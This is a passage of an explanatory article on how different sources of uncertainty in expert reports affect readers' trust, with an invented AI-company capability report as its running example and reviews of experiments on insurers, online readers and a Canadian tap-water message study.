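# How the source of expressed uncertainty affects trust in expert reports

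## Where uncertainty in an expert report comes from, and what trust in it means

Expert reports about safety often leave questions open. A health agency may not know whether a chemical in food causes cancer, and a company that builds AI models may not know how much damage its newest one could do. Many scientists and officials assume that admitting such gaps makes them look incompetent and reduces trust in them. Others think openness increases trust, and since the 1990s psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments to find out who is right. Most of those experiments treat all uncertainty alike, but a report can be uncertain for different reasons, and readers may forgive some more readily than others.

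Suppose a company tests whether its new AI model can break into a hospital's computer network without human help. Here are three endings for its report, all invented:

- "We do not know whether the model can do this. Our tests lasted four hours each, and nobody has run longer ones."
- "We do not know whether the model can do this. Of the ten security specialists who studied our tests, five concluded that it can and five that it cannot."
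- "We will not state whether the model can do this. We have run longer tests and have decided not to publish the results."

Every ending leaves the hospital question unanswered. Do readers who learn that the specialists disagree, or that the results exist but are unpublished, think less of the company or believe its report less than readers who learn that nobody ran the tests?

### The reasons for not knowing

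The *source of uncertainty* is the reason for not knowing something, whether stated in the report or inferred by the reader. Psychologists also use "source" to mean the speaker, as in "source credibility". A less confusing word for the speaker is *issuer*, meaning the body that publishes the report and is responsible for it.

*Missing data* are evidence that nobody has, either because nobody gathered it or because nobody could. Readers may judge the two cases differently, since they can blame a company for not running longer tests when it could have, but not for lacking a measurement that was impossible to make.

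*Contradictory data* are studies or measurements whose results cannot both be right. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) cite an example in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field. One household survey estimated 601,027 violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006 (95% interval 426,369 to 793,663), and another estimated 151,000 (95% interval 104,000 to 223,000). A 95% interval is a range calculated so that the method captures the true value 95 times in 100. These two intervals do not overlap, but someone who read only one of the surveys would not have known about the conflict.

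*Expert disagreement* means that experts draw opposite conclusions on the same question. It often accompanies contradictory data, but either can occur alone. Ten specialists can agree that the tests conflict, or they can draw opposite conclusions from a single test whose results none of them disputes. *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) divides uncertainty into four types and puts both disagreement and contradictory data under "consensus uncertainty".

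*Withheld information* is evidence that the issuer has and chooses not to show. It differs from the other sources because the reader may be the only one who is uncertain. The company in the invented example might know what its model can do. This may be why van der Bles and colleagues do not include withholding among their four sources of scientific uncertainty, which are variation between samples or repeated measurements, inadequate measurement, limited knowledge of underlying processes, and expert disagreement.

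An issuer can announce that it is withholding something, as the invented company does, or keep quiet about it. It can also withhold its doubts. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons programmes that made the case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the original secret assessments had contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence, and that these were missing from the public version or not clear enough in it. Readers could not react to this omission when the dossier came out because they could not see it. Withheld information affects trust only once the issuer admits it, someone exposes it or the reader suspects it.

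*Imprecision* is uncertainty stated as a range, an interval or a probability. It is a way of expressing uncertainty, which may come from any of the other sources. Barack Obama described an example in a 2011 documentary about the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which van der Bles and colleagues quote. Some intelligence officers had put the chance that bin Laden was there at 30 or 40 per cent, and others at 80 or 90 per cent. Obama summed up the discussion as "basically 50–50". Anyone who heard only that summary would have taken it for an ordinary probability and not realised how much the experts disagreed.

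A real report can contain all of these at once. The invented company might estimate the model's success rate at between 10 and 30 per cent, admit that its tests were short, mention that an outside laboratory got the opposite result, report that two of its advisers disagree about what this means, and black out an appendix. If readers then trusted the company less, nobody could tell from their ratings which of the five had reduced their trust.

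### Doubt about a quantity and doubt about the evidence

A second distinction is independent of the first. Van der Bles and colleagues call uncertainty *direct* when it concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and *indirect* when it concerns the quality of the underlying evidence. In a criminal trial, uncertainty about whether the accused is guilty is direct, while uncertainty about whether the forensic expert is competent or whether someone contaminated the sample is indirect.

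Their main example of both levels in one document comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. The reviewers asked whether immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy helps cancer patients to live longer. They reported a hazard ratio of 0.94, which means that treated patients had a 6 per cent lower risk of dying in a given period, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.06. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the direct uncertainty is considerable. The treatment might help a little, do nothing or do slight harm. But the reviewers also graded the evidence as "high-quality", the top of a four-step scale, so they were fairly sure of the studies despite being unsure of the effect. A narrow interval calculated from bad studies is just as possible, and more misleading because the number looks exact.

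In the invented report, "we do not know whether the model can do this" is direct uncertainty, and the remark about four-hour tests is indirect. The disagreement among the specialists is also indirect, if we follow the climate researchers who grade their confidence in a finding partly by how much experts agree. The unpublished results fit neither level well, because the evidence behind them may be excellent.

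Experts can also combine the levels before a report reaches the reader, by translating their misgivings about weak studies into estimates of possible bias and widening the interval accordingly. That may be good statistics, but a reader who sees only the wider interval cannot respond to the reason for it. The distinction also matters for the evidence on trust, because van der Bles and colleagues' review of the psychological effects of stating uncertainty covered only the direct kind and left the quality of evidence for separate treatment.

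### What the studies measure

"Trust in a report" can mean several things, and researchers measure them with different questions. Gustafson and Rice sort the usual outcomes into belief in the claim, the credibility of whoever makes it, and the intention to act on it.

*Trust in the issuer* is the reader's rating of the issuer as competent, honest or well-meaning. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) introduced a widely used questionnaire for measuring it. Readers rate an expert on fourteen seven-point items, each running between two opposite adjectives. Six items measure expertise (competent–incompetent, qualified–unqualified), four measure integrity (honest–dishonest, sincere–insincere) and four measure benevolence (considerate–inconsiderate, responsible–irresponsible). The three scales overlap, especially integrity and benevolence,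 but are distinct enough to score separately. Hendriks and colleagues designed the questionnaire for individual scientists whom readers meet online, so applying it to a ministry or a company goes somewhat beyond its intended use.

The separate scores matter because different sources of uncertainty plausibly reduce different parts of trust. Missing data might make an issuer look less competent, while withheld information bears on its honesty. Hendriks and colleagues assumed the second link when they tested their scales. To portray a scientist of low integrity, they described a neurologist whose colleagues reported that he had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results. An experimenter who averages all fourteen ratings into one score could miss a sharp fall in perceived honesty if perceived competence held steady.

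*Belief in the claim* is how much the reader accepts what the issuer says. *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, an experiment with online health forums, measured it separately from trust by asking participants how much they agreed with an expert's answer and having them rate the expert on the adjective scales. The two can move in opposite directions. A reader who learns that nobody has run the longer tests may find the company refreshingly honest and, for the same reason, stop believing that its model is safe. Another may despise the company for hiding its results and still accept every figure it published.

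*Willingness to follow advice* is even less closely tied to trust, and it depends partly on what the advice is. A *reassuring message* reports little or no risk and advises no precaution, while a *warning message* reports a risk and advises a precaution. Distrust may lead a reader to take more care after a reassuring message but less after a warning. A person may also follow advice she distrusts if doing so takes little effort or money. For example, she may boil her water for a week even if she thinks the agency advising it is probably wrong.

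Some questionnaires measure belief and intended behaviour together. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, a study of a fictitious researcher who criticises their own work, one credibility score combines participants' expectation that the researcher's future findings will be credible with their intention to consider those findings in daily life. A change in that score could come from belief, intended behaviour or both.

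People's stated intentions can also differ from what they do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people who tell pollsters they mistrust companies and professions still drink tap water and ask for operations. She thought their behaviour was better evidence than their answers when they have alternatives, since those who really mistrust tap water can buy bottled water. She conceded that when people have no alternative, their behaviour shows neither trust nor mistrust. A low rating on a questionnaire therefore records an attitude, but doesn't show how much that attitude affects behaviour.

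### Winning trust and deserving it

Philosophers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or body being trusted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, a trustworthy party is at least competent and willing to do what others rely on it to do. Trust is *justified* when the truster has good grounds for it and *well-grounded* when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Trust can meet either condition without the other. For example, a reader may have good grounds to trust a report whose issuer has skilfully hidden the bad results, in which case the trust is justified but not well-grounded.

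So a rise in trust is not always good. In a later lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gave examples of misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust: investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children. She argued that polls show whom people trust but not who deserves it, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Charlotte Dries, who runs experiments on stated uncertainty at the Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Potsdam, said in an interview with Undark, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, that scientists should aim to be trustworthy, and that whether the audience then trusts them is "a different story".

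Experiments on trust can give only limited guidance on how companies should report uncertainty. If readers rated a company lower for reporting that its advisers disagreed, the company would have lost trust by being candid, but that would not justify hiding the disagreement. Readers who rated it lower for concealing test results might simply be judging well.

### What a fair comparison requires

To learn whether the source of uncertainty affects trust, an experimenter has to give different readers different versions of the same report and compare their ratings. In *random assignment*, the experimenter chooses each reader's version by chance. Without it, people who already dislike AI companies might be more likely to read the version about hidden results, and their ratings would reflect that dislike.

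The versions should also differ in one source of uncertainty at a time and keep the amount constant. Gustafson and Rice found six earlier studies that compared types of uncertainty directly. Two of them compared a high level of one type with a low level of another, so a difference in ratings could have come from either the type or the level.

The balance of evidence should also stay the same between versions, but it changes a lot in the invented report. The missing-data ending gives no evidence that the model is dangerous, while the disagreement ending says that five specialists think it is. A reader who becomes more worried after the second ending has learned something about the model and may not think any worse of the company. A fairer comparison would tell readers of both endings that the evidence for and against danger is equally strong. Even that wouldn't fully work for withheld results,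 because readers can reasonably guess that a company hides what would embarrass it, and no wording fully removes that guess.

Finally, some readers need a version with no stated uncertainty. If trust is lower after expert disagreement than after missing data, disagreement may have lowered trust, or the admission of missing data may have raised it. Only ratings from people who read about neither can show which happened. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, raise this problem about an experiment in which people read that science evolves before they saw conflicting health advice. Without an uncertainty-free version for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether reading this makes people more receptive to uncertainty or just to science. However, a report without uncertainty makes a firmer claim, which complicates any comparison of belief.

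Two statistical terms come up constantly in this literature. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one thing the experimenter varies depends on another, as it would if expert disagreement lowered trust in reassuring messages and left trust in warnings untouched. The *standardised difference*, or Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread within a group:

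d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a drop of 0.3 points is an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect this small, the two groups overlap almost entirely, and about 58 per cent of the more trusting group would score above the other group's average. An experimenter needs roughly 400 readers per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. One of the six studies that Gustafson and Rice examined had fewer than 20.

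## Experts who disagree versus experts who agree that the evidence is mixed

Suppose the ten security specialists in the invented report have all studied the same ten tests. In one version of the report, five specialists conclude that the model can break into a hospital's network and the other five conclude that it cannot. In the other version, all ten agree that five tests suggest it can and five suggest it cannot, and say they don't know which tests to believe.

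A reader who gives every specialist and every test the same weight reaches the same answer from both versions. If "it can" counts as 1 and "it cannot" as 0, the divided specialists average

(5 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.5

Each of the united specialists puts the chance at five in ten, so they average

(10 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5

Both versions lead this reader to put the chance of danger at 50 per cent, so if she trusts the divided specialists less, it can't be because their version contains more evidence of danger.

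The calculation depends on the equal weights. A reader who counts each alarmed specialist twice but treats all the tests alike gets 10/15, or 67 per cent, from the divided specialists and still 50 per cent from the united ones. Also, when five specialists say that the model can do it and five say that it can't, five must be wrong, whereas none of the united specialists has to be. So a reader who thinks less of the divided group isn't necessarily being unfair.

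### Smithson's three studies

In *Conflict aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson reported three studies in which people compared two equally believable sources who contradicted each other with two who agreed on a vague message. Both pairs of messages carried equivalent information. Psychologists call the vague message "ambiguous", which here means roughly "imprecise".

People generally preferred to deal with the sources who agreed, a preference Smithson named *conflict aversion*. They also rated the conflicting sources as less credible.

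When the outcome was good, people clearly avoided the option with conflicting sources, but when it was bad their choices split almost evenly. They even preferred conflicting sources when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, perhaps because one of the two sources still gave them some hope. Conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad, so a person could choose the option with conflicting sources and still find those sources less credible. AI safety reports mostly concern bad outcomes. If Smithson's results carry over to them, readers might show little aversion to disagreement in their choices but still trust the disagreeing specialists less.

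Smithson offered two explanations: conflict makes people suspect that the sources are not trustworthy or credible, and it forces people to take sides. Someone who hears two sources disagree has to disagree with at least one of them, but if both say the evidence is mixed, the listener can accept what both say and only has to tolerate the uncertainty. A third possibility is that people find contradictions unpleasant. Earlier research has linked conflicting information to annoyance, frustration and distress.

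### What insurers charged

Insurers work with uncertain forecasts, and their prices measure how much they dislike a risk. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and more when the uncertainty came from disagreement among experts than when it came from an imprecise forecast.

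Four years later a larger team put similar questions to American insurers and got a less tidy result. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, analysed answers from 80 people, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes in an area exposed to fire, flood or hurricanes, where severe damage to a home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the annual probability of that damage, in one of three forms:

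- Both firms confidently said 1 per cent.
- Both said that a precise estimate was difficult but agreed on a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent.
- One firm confidently said 0.5 per cent and the other confidently said 2 per cent.

Every insurer priced all three hazards, each with a different form of estimate, so there were 25 to 29 answers for each combination of hazard and form. The insurers answered questions about the firms, then gave the lowest premium they would accept, excluding administrative costs. The table shows geometric mean premiums for one-year contracts, which a few very high answers distort less than they would ordinary averages. The last column gives the share of insurers who rated both firms as competent, in the same order as the premiums.

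| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% | Rated both firms competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 | 100%, 79%, 60% |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 | 88%, 85%, 76% |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 | 66%, 80%, 69% |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 | 84%, 81%, 69% |

The shared range and the conflicting estimates have the same balance of evidence. In both cases, the midpoint of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent and the geometric mean is 1 per cent. The comparison with the precise estimate is harder to interpret. An insurer who uses the midpoint expects to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and so would charge 25 per cent more even if indifferent to uncertainty. The average premium rose by almost exactly that much between the precise estimate and the range. The team tried to correct for this and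 still found that insurers charged extra for uncertainty, but the correction was too small because it put the expected loss at $1,125.

Across all hazards, insurers charged 4.5 per cent more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. If the two versions had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 45 per cent of the time (p = 0.45). The American survey therefore did not confirm what Cabantous had found in France. The direction of the difference also depends on the type of average. The median premium was higher under disagreement ($1,925, against $1,500 under the range), but the ordinary mean was $34 lower.

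When the firms disagreed, insurers charged 8.5 per cent more to cover floods and 13.9 per cent more to cover hurricanes, though with so few answers neither increase was statistically significant. For house fires, they charged less when the firms disagreed than under the range. One-year premiums were 8.3 per cent lower (p = 0.049), and annual premiums on a twenty-year contract were 29.4 per cent lower (p = 0.013), averaging $1,256 instead of $1,780. The one-year result is fragile because the median premium was $1,500 in both versions.

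Cabantous and her colleagues suggested that insurers worry more about disagreement when losses could be catastrophic, and that insurers already have plenty of data on house fires. This could explain why disagreement did not raise the price of fire insurance, but not why it lowered the price. Perhaps some insurers relied on their own knowledge of fires, decided that the firm with the higher estimate had made a mistake, and set a price closer to the lower estimate.

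### Why a premium does not measure trust

In the fire results, insurers charged lower premiums when the firms disagreed than when they gave a shared range, even though they trusted the firms less. The share of insurers who rated both firms as competent fell from 79 to 60 per cent, and the share who thought that at least one firm had done its work badly rose from 17 to 44 per cent. An insurer who distrusts the firm with the higher estimate may charge less, and one who distrusts the firm with the lower estimate may charge more. So although a premium measures aversion to a risk, it doesn't measure how much an insurer trusts whoever estimated that risk.

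The competence ratings are therefore more useful here than the prices. Over the three hazards, 84 per cent of insurers rated both firms as competent when they agreed on a precise figure, 81 per cent when they agreed on a range and 69 per cent when they disagreed. Agreeing on a range hardly lowered the firms' overall ratings, and disagreeing lowered them more. Cabantous and colleagues tested only the difference between disagreement and the precise figure, which was significant on a one-sided test, mostly because of the ratings for fire. The gap of 12.5 percentage points between disagreement and the range could still be due to chance, with 80 ratings on each side.

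The wording of the question also makes the ratings look harsher than they are. The middle of the seven-point scale was labelled "At least one firm is not competent". Of the 80 insurers, 19 chose that point when the firms disagreed and 11 when they agreed on a range. Only six went below it when the firms disagreed, compared with four when they agreed on a range. Most of the drop in ratings therefore reflects something that nearly follows from the disagreement itself, since two firms can't both be right if one says 0.5 per cent and the other says 2.

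When the firms disagreed about floods, all 29 insurers who saw that version agreed that the probability was very difficult to estimate, and only five thought a firm had done its work badly.

What readers expect from experts seems to matter too. Only 15 per cent of insurers found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise probability of house fire, but 52 per cent found it unusual for hurricanes. Hurricane forecasts depend on climate models and their assumptions, so insurers may be used to seeing forecasts differ. Disagreement significantly reduced ratings of competence only for fire. Tests of what a new AI model can do are more like hurricane forecasts than fire statistics, because there is little past experience to draw on. Professional readers of AI reports may therefore forgive disagreement more easily than the fire results suggest, though three hazards are limited evidence for this.

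### Later experiments on credibility

Smithson and three colleagues returned to the question with larger samples of ordinary readers in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), which reports three online experiments with British and American adults. In the first, 100 people read two bloggers' estimates about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones, such as the percentage of patients who would improve on the medicine. For half the participants, both bloggers said 30 to 70 per cent; for the rest, one blogger said 30 per cent and the other said 70.

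Participants then rated the sources' credibility from 0 to 100. The bloggers who agreed on a range averaged 41, and those who disagreed averaged 24. The effect was large in each scenario (Cohen's d of about 0.8). Nobody saw both versions, so participants weren't just responding to the contrast between them.

The second experiment used only the medicine, and its 195 participants saw both versions. Some read that the sources were doctors, some that they were politicians, and the rest learned nothing about their jobs. Disagreement lowered credibility in every group:

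- Doctors fell from 62 to 51.
- Politicians fell from 41 to 26.
- Sources with no stated job fell from 49 to 38.

Disagreeing doctors thus scored about as high as agreeing strangers. Doctors were more credible overall, but the drop in credibility from disagreeing was not significantly smaller for them than for the others. If the same holds for AI reports, well-known evaluators would start with more trust and still lose some by disagreeing. However, the participants knew nothing about the medicine or the people assessing it, and they had no reports or methods to examine. A specialist who can read the evaluators' methods can judge them better by those methods than by whether they agree.

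Participants also felt less certain that the medicine worked when the sources disagreed, with average certainty falling from 44 to 32 out of 100. Some of that fall may have nothing to do with trust, because two readers can expect the same value on average and still differ in how uncertain they are. If one reader treats every value between 30 and 70 per cent as equally likely, the standard deviation is about 11.5 percentage points. If another thinks the answer is either 30 or 70 per cent, the standard deviation is 20 points, although both expect 50 per cent on average.

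In the second experiment, 36 per cent of participants rated the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones. These people were somewhat more inclined to trust strangers in general. Some of them may also have answered inconsistently. In the thesis *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, Zhu compared three measures of people's preferences between uncertain options and found that one-off answers were not very reliable when people took the test again. If single credibility ratings are equally unreliable, 36 per cent may overstate how many people really don't mind disagreement.

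Experiments on choices give more mixed results. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain prize. It made no difference whether the chance of winning was given as a range or as two conflicting figures. But when they chose directly between a range and otherwise identical conflicting figures, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting figures. A poster on the same project, *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023), gives an example of a direct choice, between a chance of "5% to 25%" and two separate estimates of 5 and 25 per cent.

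This matters because a reader of a real report normally sees only one version. The lottery results suggest that disagreement might then have little effect on her decision. But Zhu and colleagues' first experiment suggests that she would still find the disagreeing experts less credible, and its separate groups also differed in how attractive they found the uncertain options. The results may differ because the lotteries offered a choice of money prizes, while the bloggers were people making claims.

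### Which explanation fits

Lost credibility appears to be one reason people avoid conflicting information. When Zhu and colleagues made the sources more or less credible by changing their jobs, the medicine became more or less appealing too. In their first experiment, lower credibility statistically accounted for about a third of the effect of disagreement on preferences.

Their third experiment, with 240 people, tested whether learning that the sources were doctors would restore the credibility lost through disagreement. In one group, credibility fell from 54 to 39 when the sources disagreed, then returned to 55 once participants learned that the sources were doctors. The preference for the agreeing sources' medicine shrank until it was no longer significant. But this compared doctors who disagreed with strangers who agreed. The second experiment had already shown that doctors who agree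 score even higher, so disagreement still lowered credibility, although the doctor label made up for the loss.

Another partial explanation is pessimism. In *Ambiguity and conflict aversion when uncertainty is in the outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues found that people avoid conflicting information partly because it leads them to forecast worse outcomes. They may feel that they have to pick one estimate and that the gloomier one is safer. Some of the American insurers seem to have done this. When the firms disagreed about floods, the median one-year premium was $2,000, equal to the expected loss on the higher estimate. Pessimism can explain a high premium even if the insurers' trust in the firms didn't fall.

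There is less support for the idea that people dislike taking sides. Smithson's third study in 1999 found no evidence that identifying with one of the sources changed people's preferences or credibility ratings. In the lottery experiments, agreeable people, who might be expected to mind disagreeing with others the most, were no more averse to conflict than anyone else. Neither result rules out the explanation, since people may dislike contradicting an expert even if they feel no loyalty to that expert. Contradictions may also be unpleasant in themselves, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor the American insurance survey measured how the disagreement made participants feel.

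The data also don't show whether people suspect incompetence or bias when experts disagree. Zhu and colleagues asked a single question about credibility because people in a pilot study had given very similar answers to questions about trustworthiness and competence. The insurance survey covered competence and the quality of the firms' work, but not honesty. Ordinary people have their own theories about why experts disagree, and it matters to a company whether readers think its advisers are incompetent or biased because someone has paid them.

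Zhu and colleagues also had participants rate both sources together, so the study can't show whether both lost credibility or only one did. Confidence may protect an expert's credibility in a dispute, since Baillon et al. (2012) found that people gave extra weight to whoever expressed certainty. If readers do the same with AI evaluations, a cautious evaluator whose evidence is no worse could still lose influence to a more confident one.

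These experiments differ from the invented report in two ways. First, the agreeing advisers in the insurance survey and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments gave a range, which isn't quite the same as agreeing that half the studies point one way and half the other. An experiment with messages about tap water failed to separate conflict among experts from conflict in the data. Second, the insurers and online readers rated the people who disagreed, but the reader of a company's report also judges the company that chose to publish the disagreement. She might think less of the ten specialists and more of the company for printing both opinions.

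## The tap-water experiment: disagreement, contradictory data and missing data compared

In *Public Reactions to Risk Messages Communicating Different Sources of Uncertainty*, the psychologists Markon and Lemyre (2013) made up a microbe in Canadian tap water and wrote government messages about it. Some versions mentioned expert disagreement, some contradictory data, some missing data, and some no uncertainty. They asked readers how much they trusted the government that reported the uncertainty, not how much they trusted the experts who disagreed.

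### Eight messages about a microbe

In an online survey answered in English or French, 434 Canadian adults first rated the risk of ordinary tap water and their confidence in the federal government. Each then imagined receiving a message from the government and read one of eight versions of it, which the software picked at random.

All eight began with the same news. A natural micro-organism called KRP56 had turned up in lakes and rivers across the country for the first time. Purification did not remove it, and tap water contained very small amounts. The government then described the evidence and gave its advice. In the four reassuring messages, it recommended drinking tap water as normal, without worrying about KRP56. It described the evidence in one of these ways:

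- **No stated uncertainty:** current scientific studies show no risk to human health.
- **Expert disagreement:** some experts maintain that there is a risk, but others say there is none.
- **Contradictory data:** some scientific data suggest a risk, but other data indicate that there is none.
- **Missing data:** scientific data are lacking, but the preliminary data available indicate no risk.

In the four warning messages, the government recommended drinking no tap water until KRP56 was gone, and the current studies or preliminary data pointed to a risk. In the statements about expert disagreement and contradictory data, only the order of the two sides changed, so that the side supporting the advice always came last.

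On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 8 ("extremely"), participants then rated how much they trusted the government about KRP56, how risky they thought the microbe was to their health, how acceptable they found it in tap water, and how much they would consider drinking the water.

### Trust in the government

After a reassuring message, trust in the government averaged 3.63 among people who had read that experts disagreed, 3.90 among those who had read that data were contradictory, and 4.95 among those who had read that data were missing. The missing-data group trusted the government significantly more than the disagreement group did (p = 0.006). The difference between the missing-data and contradictory-data groups only just reached significance (p = 0.05). After a warning, the source of uncertainty made no significant difference to trust.

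The effect of the source of uncertainty on trust depended on whether the message was reassuring or a warning (interaction p = 0.012). Averaged over both kinds of message, the source had no significant effect (p = 0.117), so the overall tests do not show that disagreement lowers trust in general. The kind of advice also had no significant overall effect (p = 0.237).

The table gives the average ratings for the reassuring messages, and perceived risk for the warnings too.

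| Stated uncertainty | Trust (reassuring) | Intention to drink (reassuring) | Perceived risk (reassuring) | Perceived risk (warning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 4.4 (estimate) | 3.59 | 4.15 | 5.56 |
| Expert disagreement | 3.63 | 3.69 | 4.49 | 4.67 |
| Contradictory data | 3.90 | 3.56 | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| Missing data | 4.95 | 4.89 | 3.69 | 5.43 |

### Lower than what?

Two differences in trust were significant, both between the missing-data message and another message. Neither expert disagreement nor contradictory data significantly lowered trust compared with the message that stated no uncertainty.

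Markon and Lemyre show the average for that message only in a chart, but the other figures give a rough estimate. Trust after all four reassuring messages averaged 4.23. If the four groups were the same size, the missing average is

4 × 4.23 − (3.63 + 3.90 + 4.95) = 4.44

This estimate puts trust about 0.8 points lower after expert disagreement, and about 0.5 points higher after missing data, than after no stated uncertainty. If it is right, the 1.32-point gap between disagreement and missing data arose partly because reporting the dispute lowered trust and partly because admitting that data were missing raised it.

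The experiment was too small to confirm either part. Eight groups can be compared in 28 pairs, and with so many comparisons some gaps will look significant by chance. Markon and Lemyre therefore used a correction that requires larger gaps. The difference between contradictory and missing data, 1.05 points, was right at the threshold, so gaps of 0.8 and 0.5 points would both be too small to count as significant. Markon and Lemyre nevertheless write in their discussion that disagreement and contradictory data affected trust "negatively" when the message was reassuring. Their results show only that trust was lower than after the admission of missing data.

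### How large the difference is, and who produced it

The standard deviations of the disagreement and missing-data groups combine to about 1.79, which gives an effect size of

d = (4.95 − 3.63) / 1.79 = 0.74

That is close to a large effect. About 77 per cent of the people who read about missing data would trust the government more than the average person who read about disagreement.

The estimate is imprecise, though. After Markon and Lemyre removed eight people with very unusual combinations of answers, each message had about 53 readers. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.0 points, and correcting for the number of comparisons would widen it. Because a gap had to exceed about one point to count as significant, the significant gaps are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

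Small groups also weaken the finding that the source of uncertainty didn't matter in the warnings, because the experiment would probably have missed a real difference of half a point. But expert disagreement, at least, didn't appear to lower trust. Trust averaged 4.64 when the government reported the disagreement and warned people anyway, slightly above the 4.45 average for all the warnings.

The researchers also had no hypothesis about trust. Markon first reported the experiment in a doctoral thesis, Lalande-Markon (2011), *Perceptions et réponses du public aux incertitudes associées aux risques de santé*, and its hypotheses concern only perceived risk, acceptability and the intention to drink. Even for those outcomes, comparisons between sources of uncertainty within the same kind of advice were exploratory. Because the trust result was unpredicted and came from groups of 53, it needs to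 be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

The participants were not typical Canadians either. The research team recruited them through snowball sampling, e-mailing acquaintances, who could pass the invitation on. Two-thirds of the sample were women, almost four in five were under 45, and more than 60 per cent had a university education. The eight groups did not differ significantly in their initial attitudes. Random assignment keeps the sample's makeup from biasing the comparison between messages, but it can't show that other people would react the same way. Acquaintances of people who study risk communication might, for instance, respond more favourably than most to officials who admit what they don't know.

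### Did disagreement cancel the advice?

The ratings of perceived risk suggest that advice loses its influence when experts disagree. With no stated uncertainty, people who read the warning rated the risk 1.41 points higher than people who read the reassurance. With missing data the difference was 1.74 points, and both differences were highly significant. The difference was only 0.18 points with expert disagreement and 0.32 with contradictory data, and neither was significant. Ratings of acceptability followed much the same pattern. Markon and Lemyre concluded that people had discounted the government's advice and relied on simpler facts, such as the novelty of the microbe.

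Another explanation is that people followed the evidence in all eight messages, rather than the government's advice. When the government stated no uncertainty, the evidence differed along with the advice, because the studies showed no risk in the reassuring message and a risk in the warning message. The preliminary data in the two missing-data messages differed in the same way. But the two disagreement messages contained the same evidence, with some experts on each side, and the two contradictory-data messages also contained the same evidence as each other. A reader who looked only at the evidence would have rated the risk differently in the first two cases and the same in the others, which is roughly what the participants did. So the advice may have had little influence even when nobody disagreed, which would have left little influence for disagreement to remove.

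Markon and Lemyre could not separate the two explanations because none of their messages paired undisputed studies with advice that went against them, as in "studies show no risk, but we recommend not drinking the water".

Their results do count against a stronger idea. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, has proposed that people who are ambivalent about a risk behave like the other end of a seesaw, focusing on whichever side the communicator neglects. Readers who knew about the disagreement should then have worried more after a reassurance than after a warning, but they worried about equally after both.

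The results for intention to drink tap water are harder to explain. After the reassuring messages, people were more willing to drink if the government had admitted that data were missing (4.89) than if it had mentioned expert disagreement (3.69, p = 0.045) or contradictory data (3.56, p = 0.01). Those told about missing data were also more willing than people whose message mentioned no uncertainty (3.59, p = 0.021). This last result is the only significant difference, on any of the four questions, between a message that stated uncertainty and one that gave the same advice without it.

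This result is odd because "preliminary" data are weaker evidence than "current scientific studies", so someone who weighed only the evidence should have been less willing to drink after the admission. Perhaps candour made the reassurance more convincing, or perhaps the people who read the plain reassurance happened to be cautious. The results for the warnings don't support a general benefit of candour, since admitting missing data did not make people noticeably more inclined to obey them. Intention to drink averaged 3.02 after the warning with missing data and 3.09 after the warnings as a whole.

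Disagreement barely changed people's intentions compared with the plain reassurance (3.69 against 3.59). If the trust estimate of 4.4 is roughly right, people who read about the disagreement trusted the government less but were similarly willing to drink the water.

### Evidence that fits the advice

The comparison of trust has the same problem as the comparison of risk, because the two messages differ in the balance of evidence as well as in the source of uncertainty. In the reassuring missing-data message, the government says that data are lacking and that the available data support its advice. In the disagreement message, the government gives the opposite view equal weight.

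A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that KRP56 is harmless. She learns of one preliminary study that found no risk, and she thinks this result is twice as likely if the microbe is harmless as if it is harmful. That ratio of 2 is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

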